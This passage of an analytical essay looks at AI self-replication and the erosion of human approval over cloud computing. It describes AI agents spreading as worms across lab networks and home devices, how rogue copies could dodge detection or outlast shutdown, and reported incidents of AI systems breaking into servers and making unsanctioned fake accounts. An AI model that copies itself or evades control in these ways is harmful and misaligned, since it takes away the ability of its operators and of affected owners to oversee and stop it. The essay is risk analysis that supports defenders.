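*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a similar program on a laboratory network. The program set up a working model on GPU machines in 68.8% of 32 attempts. In the main experiments, though, the copies didn't have to set up a model on each new machine because they shared a pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied. On average the program spread to 20.4 of 33 machines, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which notes that the network was vulnerable by design.

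In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) look at hardware that no cloud provider controls. They report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps needed to spread between cheap home devices, but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger open model, could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

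Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. The devices did not require a login, so Anthropic's researchers treat the result as an upper bound. They also linked 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model on them at 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

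### Can a model pass an identity check?

The latest published score for identity checks alone dates from April 2025. Models easily rented computing power through providers' websites, but AISI found that they completely failed its identity-check test. They would therefore have struggled to use ordinary financial services without a person's help. AISI's December 2025 figures cover identity checks along with other skills, but include no separate score for them.

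That failure is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would also matter less if an AI system could use its owner's account, steal a key or persuade a person to take the check for it. AISI should publish the identity-check score separately when it next runs these tests, because providers and regulators are relying more heavily on such checks.

### The case that hardware owners can always refuse

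Models need chips to run on, however good they become at hacking, and whoever has the chips can turn them off. A few companies own most of the advanced chips. A large population of copies would also be expensive, and somebody would notice the missing capacity or the unpaid bill. A thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 H100s, which would cost about $2 million a day to rent and draw about 20 megawatts.

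This is a good argument about large numbers of large models, but it is weaker for the first few copies, because a thief who needs two GPUs for a weekend may cost the victim only about $500. When an owner's software adds a copy, the provider could refuse but has no reason to, since the owner is a paying customer.

AI companies also have a strong defense against their own systems, because they own or rent the machines and can turn them off once they know which ones a rogue system is using. METR studied how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use AI internally. According to the podcast host Wiblin, it concluded that models now had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside an AI company. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?* adds that METR expected such deployments to fail if the company actively investigated or shut them down.

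Home devices are the hardest case. Every TV box has an owner who could unplug it, but most owners would never learn that it was running part of a model. Refusing to host the model would then depend on thousands of households, or on internet providers and manufacturers acting for them. Such devices could hardly run a large model at a useful speed, so hardware limits protect against the most capable systems for now.

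### The case that automation removed the decision

A cloud request usually succeeds even if everyone ignores it, which was not true of a purchase order. The automatic checks don't cover which model will run or whether another copy is a good idea. Even if a company restored human approval, its reviewers would probably miss most bad requests. Palisade's agents also needed only 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. On this view, being able to shut a system down does not give its owner a decision about copying, because nobody asks the owner.

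The description fits an owner's scaling software very well, but people gave up little when they stopped approving each copy. A manager has no useful opinion on whether a customer-facing service needs a fourth copy on a busy Monday. The engineer who set the limit at ten copies made the more important choice, and can still lower that limit.

Automated provisioning has removed a real obstacle to thieves, since someone with a stolen password could not have gotten a company's purchasing department to buy and install eight servers overnight. But automated systems also reject some requests, and a default GPU quota of zero would still stop many thieves.

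An AI system that breaks into a running server does not need to provision a new one. Palisade's agents never requested capacity from a provider, so requiring a person to approve every new server would not have stopped them. Such approval would help only against AI systems that have to request capacity.

### The case that people now decide earlier

When a company publishes a model's weights, it makes one decision for every copy that anyone will ever run. If it keeps them private, it can still choose its customers and withdraw the service. Contracts set how many GPUs a customer may use, and whoever issues credentials decides which programs may start servers. These decisions are few, so people can spend weeks on each one.

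This account best explains copies that an owner runs. People chose to release the model, signed the contract and set the limit, and software works within those choices. The account also shows where to intervene when an agent copies itself on its owner's cluster, because someone gave that agent permission to start jobs.

Keeping a model private works less well against thieves, because the developer's decision doesn't bind someone who steals the weights. Protection against theft comes from the developer's security. Once weights are published, a thief has only computing power left to steal. Every set of weights that Palisade's agents copied was already public, and the developer could not have recalled any of them.

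Companies may also give little weight to copying when they decide whether to release a model. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI moved self-replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so self-replication no longer holds up releases. Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped it from the thresholds for one of its higher levels of safeguards. Both companies may still test for self-replication, and their tests of hacking skills could catch some of the same danger. But a company cannot claim to decide about copying at release if a replication test could not delay the release.

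One developer's refusal to release a dangerous model also offers only temporary protection. AISI found that two recent open models had hacking skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If copying skills follow the same pattern, withholding a model would delay public access to that level of ability by several months. That could give other companies time to fix their servers, but it wouldn't by itself prevent copies from eventually running.

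### Stopping a copy that is already running

| Where the copy runs | Who can stop it | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner's cluster or cloud account | The owner, or the provider | Telling it apart from authorized copies |
| A stolen cloud account | The account's owner, or the provider | The thief may have created other keys |
| An account that the thief or AI system pays for | The provider | Nobody complains about the bill |
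| A hacked server | The server's owner or host | The owner may not know |
| Home devices | Each household, or its internet provider | There is no central switch |
| Someone else's model, through an API | The company that serves the model | Linking the requests to one agent |

Once a cloud customer or provider decides to act, shutting down a server that runs a copied AI system usually takes minutes. The person responding should cancel the copy's credentials first, or the copy may start a replacement. Noticing the copy can take much longer. The median time to notice an intrusion of any kind was 14 days in 2025.

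The outcome depends on how many new copies each one starts before somebody removes it. If an average copy runs for a time *L* and starts a new one every *T*, it leaves behind

*L* ÷ *T* new copies.

The population of copies shrinks if each copy makes, on average, fewer than one new copy before defenders remove it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in about a third of its attempts in Palisade's tests and took about 50 minutes per successful copy. If failed attempts took as long, a copy would make a new one every two and a half hours, so defenders would have to remove the average copy sooner than that to shrink the population. If removal took 14 days, each copy could make about 134 others.

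The Decoder reports that Palisade's simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. Real spread would be much slower, because an agent would have to find vulnerable GPU servers and would soon run short of them. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on home devices to take days to double. If doubling took three days, defenders would have roughly three days to remove each copy, but they would have to do it in thousands of homes.

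A server's owner can stop a program without identifying it as an AI. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one outside expert described Palisade's agent as "more a worm with a planner attached", and an owner can disconnect a worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that dividing up networks, canceling credentials, isolating machines and fixing flaws still cut off the paths such programs use. But knowing that the program is an AI helps the owner decide what to do next, because an ordinary worm repeats the same methods, while an AI may have used a password it found on one server to enter another by a different route.

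The signs of a copy are a large file transfer, new software for running a model and unusually heavy GPU use, but legitimate AI work produces all of them too. A provider could compare a customer's files with known weights, but that would intrude on the customer's data and could miss a compressed model, because compression changes the file. Even an exact match with Qwen would show only that the customer was using a popular model. An authorized copy and an unauthorized one can be identical, so the provider needs records of who asked for each copy to tell them apart.

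The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes an AI system acquiring resources without authorization as a sign that people are losing control of it, and identifies this sign in the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. A company can detect such activity on its own machines by matching running models to job records, but this check cannot find a copy that has already left those machines.

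Even organizations that run risky agents on purpose may not stop them at once. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its July 2026 hacking tests, in which Claude Mythos created fake accounts. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 test attempts from July 25 to 28. The attempts failed, but they continued over four days in AISI's own tests.

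Sourbut (2026) points out in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have already broken into other organizations' computers and out of their own test environments, while full escape remains hypothetical. Companies therefore have little experience of searching for an unauthorized copy. They could practice by starting a harmless extra copy on their own cluster without a job record, then measuring how long staff take to find it, cancel its credentials and shut it down.

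## Forecasting when human sign-off stops changing outcomes

Human approval now rarely affects whether a single cloud server starts, and people will probably still shape multi-year contracts for computing power in 2030. The decisions in between are harder to forecast. Many analysts predict that software will take over these decisions, but few say what result would prove the prediction wrong.

### A test that could come out false

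For this forecast, sign-off at an organization has become nominal if two things are true over a full year:

- People change fewer than 1 in 200 requests, whether by refusing them, reducing them or sending them back for edits.
- People catch fewer than 1 in 5 planted errors.

The change rate covers every request, including those that software approves alone. The detection rate leaves out planted errors that software blocks, because no person has a chance to catch them. If nobody reviews requests, both rates are zero.

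The test requires both conditions because a review's quality can't be judged from its change rate alone, as with the three teams that each approved 97% of requests. As a result, many people would call a review a formality before it met the test.

Approval of Claude Code's commands, for example, is not yet nominal, because users reject 3% of its permission prompts, six times the 0.5% limit. However, testers in the planted-command experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

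Small numbers make the change rate noisy. The manager who refused 2 of 400 GPU requests is exactly at the threshold of 1 in 200. If that were the manager's long-run rate, chance alone would produce fewer than two refusals in about 40% of years. A company needs about 600 requests in a row without a change to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 200, but only 14 planted errors, all missed, to be about as confident that the detection rate is below 1 in 5.

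The test has to run separately for each layer of decisions:

| Layer | One request | An error to plant |
|---|---|---|
| Single instance | Starting one server | An eight-GPU server in an account that only runs a website |
| Production change | A software release or an edit to an infrastructure file | A firewall rule that exposes the customer database |
| Quota or budget grant | A higher limit or a new allowance | A limit of 2,000 servers for a team whose own figures support 20 |
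| Cluster share | One project's share of a laboratory's GPUs | A proposal based on results from a faulty scoring program |
| Capacity contract | A commitment lasting several years | A draft that orders twice as many GPUs as the buyer's plan |

A company that signs three capacity contracts a year would need 200 years to collect 600, so several organizations would have to pool their records. A single contract that a person changed is enough to show that sign-off still matters at that company.

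### How quickly people hand over approval

The best usage data come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

That difference compares users with different amounts of experience, though people often read it as a trend over time. Everyone in the sample had signed up after September 19, 2025, so a user who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Users that active may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and people who disliked it may have stopped using it.

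Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. They most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. These interruptions are real supervision, but they come after the work has started. They can limit the cost of an unneeded server, but may come too late if an agent has exposed a database.

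Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff therefore had less to correct, and the drop in interventions doesn't by itself mean that they had stopped paying attention.

Anthropic reported that in June 2026 about half of command-line users had rules that automatically approve some shell commands, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it would reach 100% around June 2027. It will probably level off first, since some users will never write such a rule and auto mode gives them less reason to.

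The rejection rate is closer to what the test measures. According to Anthropic, users rejected 7% of Claude Code's prompts in the spring and 3% by August. If the rate kept falling at the same proportional pace, it would reach 0.5% around May 2027. But two figures are a poor basis for a forecast, and the people who still choose manual approval may be the more careful ones, which would push the rate back up.

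### Automatic review as the default

Vendors can change the amount of human review much faster than users change their habits. Anthropic took about six months to move auto mode from a preview to the default on every plan:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Preview for customers on the Team plan |
| July 10 | Available to all Claude Code users |
| August 14 | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
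| September 28 | Default on every plan and cloud provider, for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor |
| Late October | Start of the rollout as the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

The dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), its August announcement and its changelog. Users and administrators can still choose manual approval.

However, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, sessions still start in manual mode at organizations that use its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Unattended runs started by a script also begin in manual mode unless the customer chooses otherwise. There may be no one present in those runs, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the customer has set up a rule or program to approve it. An auditor who sees "manual" in the settings still has to find out who, if anyone,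 is approving actions.

OpenAI's staff moved in the same direction. Trębacz and colleagues reported that by the end of April 2026, automatic review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside the company, measured in tokens. The reviewer refused about 1% of the actions that reached it, so a person who refused actions at that rate would not meet the test for nominal approval.

### Why coding is an imperfect guide to infrastructure

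People can run new code, compare it with the old version and review it before release, but Anthropic warns that they may hand over control more slowly in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's data from outside customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

Infrastructure falls somewhere in between, because an engineer can test a server configuration, but a mistaken deletion takes effect immediately. Developers usually choose the approval settings on their own machines, while a company decides who may change its production systems.

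The same study includes some infrastructure work. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent was working and how much harm a mistake could do. Routine system health checks scored 8.0 for independence and 1.1 for risk, while installing fixes on live websites scored 4.8 and 3.6. Agents apparently worked far more independently when monitoring systems than when changing them.

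A person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. A company would want the opposite if complex tasks do more damage when they fail, but approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Data on coding agents probably overstate how fast people will lose influence over rare, expensive decisions such as capacity contracts, because these come up too seldom for approvers to be rushed. The same data understate how fast people lose influence over single servers, since ordinary cloud software took over most of those decisions years before coding agents existed.

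### What companies say they allow

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT leaders in May and June 2025 and found that 75% were testing or using AI agents of some kind. Only 15% were considering, testing or using fully autonomous ones.

A year later, 59.5% of 200 senior leaders at large US and Canadian companies said they already ran agents autonomously in production (Millares, 2026, *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*). This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 15%, because the surveys asked different people different questions. A company with a single agent that restarted a single program could answer yes to the later survey, and only 23.5% said they used agents broadly. Caylent, which published the survey, helps companies build cloud systems and so has an interest in the result.

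The most quoted figure from that survey is that 98% of respondents would let agents make changes in production with the right safeguards. Those safeguards can include human approval. Caylent's chief technology officer, Randall Hunt, told Millares that speed comes from letting people "rapidly approve" what agents do. A company could therefore be among the 98% and still have someone approve every change, though perhaps too quickly to catch many mistakes.

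Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* reports on a survey of 919 senior leaders by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Respondents said that people verified more than two thirds of the decisions agents made, but did not say how often verification changed a decision. The survey also found that 45% had trouble defining when an agent may act alone and when it needs approval.

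Banks and other regulated companies are more cautious. TD Bank used Microsoft's Copilot for about 15% of the work on software that rebuilds the networks in its 1,300 Canadian branches, always under close supervision. Its vice president Drew Yates told an audience "It's not open season" when asked how much freedom agents would get over infrastructure, TechTarget reported. He expected to start by letting an agent choose between automated procedures that the bank's engineers had already written.

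### Published forecasts, and two that have come due

Gartner has made the most specific forecasts, several of which other companies have repeated:

- The share of IT operations workflows with a person in the loop will fall from 95% in 2025 to 40% by 2028, according to Itential, a network automation company.
- By 2029, 70% of enterprises will use AI agents to run IT infrastructure, up from less than 5% in 2025, according to PagerDuty's *Gartner® Report*.
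- By 2030, nearly a third of organizations will run 80% of their digital workplace services autonomously, up from none in 2025. Stanish, a Gartner analyst, gave this forecast in CIO Dive.
- By 2027, 40% of enterprises will shut down autonomous agents they had been using, according to Digital Terminal's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprises Will Decommission Autonomous AI Agents by 2027*.

None of these forecasts has reached its target date. They could all be correct, because a company could shut down one agent in 2027 and rely on others by 2029.

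The most relevant forecast is that the share of workflows with people in the loop will fall from 95% to 40%. A straight line between those figures passes through about 77% in 2026. Anthropic's 73% and Dynatrace's figure of more than two thirds are not far from that, but Anthropic's counts individual actions and Dynatrace's counts decisions, not workflows. Even if the forecast is exactly right, it won't show whether people in the remaining 40% of workflows still change outcomes.

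Gartner (2026) also expects the earliest disruption in work that needs many approvals and depends on timing, where agents acting within set policies can remove the delay. If Gartner is right, production changes should lose meaningful human sign-off well before capacity contracts do.

Two predictions from AI companies can already be checked. In early August 2026, Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode the default for business customers and on other companies' clouds "in the coming month". It did so on September 28, about three weeks late. Because Anthropic was planning a change to its own product, this is better evidence of how fast a vendor can move than of anyone's skill at forecasting.

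Trębacz and colleagues hoped for a "far future" in which people could trust agents with the same permissions as employees, and added in a half-joking footnote that this might arrive "as soon as late-2026". As of December, it has not arrived, and OpenAI still limits what its own Codex agents can do without approval.

### The argument from competition

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known argument that people will lose influence over such decisions, gives no dates. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on human work and thought. Once AI does that work better and more cheaply, this dependence weakens, and so does people's ability to influence the results.

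Competition pushes companies to reduce human oversight, because a company that keeps it strict will be slower than rivals that give AI more authority, perhaps too slow to survive. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. They doubt that anyone could easily stop this shift, because companies that profit from replacing people can use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

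Cloud operations fit part of this account well. In the earlier restart example, a rival that let its agent act alone would have saved the $1,000 that waiting for approval cost. But the pressure depends on how much a delay costs. If two companies spend three months negotiating a five-year contract, neither would gain much of an advantage by skipping the day a director needs to read it.

People could also lose influence over the contract if an agent does the analysis and writes the recommendation, since the director may sign because disagreeing would take a week of work. Signature records would not reveal this, but it could be tested by planting an error in the draft and checking whether the director catches it.

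*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, sign-off would probably last longer. But recent progress has been very fast, and companies could automate much more approval with the models they already have. Anthropic found that models could work more independently than users let them.

### What keeps people signing

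After an outage, managers often bring back a human check, as Amazon did for production access in 2026. This keeps reviews from disappearing for good but doesn't ensure that they stay effective. A company should test reviewers with planted errors six months after restoring a review, when the memory of the outage has faded.

Companies want a named person to answer for an expensive mistake, and an insurer could refuse to cover a change that nobody had signed. Public evidence that insurers require such signatures for cloud operations is hard to find. These pressures also give companies more reason to keep a person signing off than to let that person decide whether the change goes ahead.

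Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop the system. The requirement was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it. For the category that includes critical digital infrastructure, it would take effect by December 2, 2027 at the latest.

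That category covers only AI used as a safety component. The law's preamble gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data center, so an agent that rents servers or installs updates would often fall outside it. Even where Article 14 applies, it generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each action. Anthropic argues that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action, since this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its planted-command experiment supports the argument.

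Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. It says a model should accept shutdown and should fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would make models more likely to obey a reviewer's refusal, but it wouldn't make reviewers refuse more often. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

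Chip shortages help keep leaders involved in allocating computing power, but shortages can end quickly. Even then, people will probably stay interested in large contracts because of the money involved. At the summer 2026 rental price, 1,000 eight-GPU servers would cost about $1.1 billion over three years, so a negotiator who cut the order by 1% would save $11 million.

### Estimates for each layer

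The probabilities below are the author's estimates, as of December 5, 2026, of the chance that sign-off meets both conditions of the test during the given year. The estimates for cluster shares are for a randomly chosen leading AI laboratory. The estimates for the other layers are for a randomly chosen organization that has at least 1,000 employees and lets AI agents change production systems.

| Layer | In 2027 | In 2029 | Observation that would change the estimate |
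|---|---|---|---|
| Single instances | 90% | 95% | Lower if company records showed people changing more than 1 in 200 server launches |
| Production changes | 20% | 45% | Lower if reviewers at real companies caught over a fifth of the planted errors that software had missed |
| Quota and budget grants | 10% | 25% | Higher if providers turned on automatic quota increases by default and finance teams let software approve budgets |
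| Cluster shares | 5% | 20% | Higher if allocations followed an agent's ranking even where leaders had first ranked projects differently |
| Capacity contracts | 1% | 5% | Higher if boards let software commit the company to contracts without a person reading them |

If 20 such organizations ran the test in 2027, about four should find that sign-off on production changes had become nominal. A result of zero or ten would be good evidence that the estimate was wrong.

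For **single instances**, the change rate is already tiny wherever software starts most servers. In the earlier scaling example, one approval covered 1,442 starts in a month. If an engineer had refused one of them, the change rate would have been 0.07%. The main exceptions are companies where a manager still reviews each expensive GPU server.

The share of production changes that reviewers alter could fall below 1 in 200 even if reviewers behaved exactly as they do now. Suppose they alter 5 of a company's 100 daily changes. If agents raise the total to more than 1,000 and reviewers still alter 5, the share falls below 1 in 200. It is uncertain how well reviewers would detect dangerous changes. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught very few of the dangerous commands that its classifier had missed, but engineers who know the system and have to repair the damage may do much better. Many large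 companies are also as cautious as TD Bank.

Software already decides most small quota requests, but human sign-off still changes budgets, which managers routinely cut. Budgets may get more scrutiny as agents do more of the work. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies can copy AI workers for the price of the computing power, so a manager who approves more computing power is in effect deciding how many workers to hire.

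Leaders at AI laboratories turn down many projects when they divide up the cluster, so the share of requests they change is still far above 1 in 200. Fast progress could change that by 2029, particularly if agents prove better than researchers at predicting which experiments will succeed. Leaders might then have good reason to accept nearly all of the agents' recommendations, and do so.

**Capacity contracts** are the least likely to lose meaningful human sign-off. They are few, slow and expensive, and the seller wants a person with the authority to commit the buyer. The 5% estimate for 2029 mostly reflects the chance that directors will still sign but rely so heavily on an agent's analysis that they no longer change the terms or notice a planted error.
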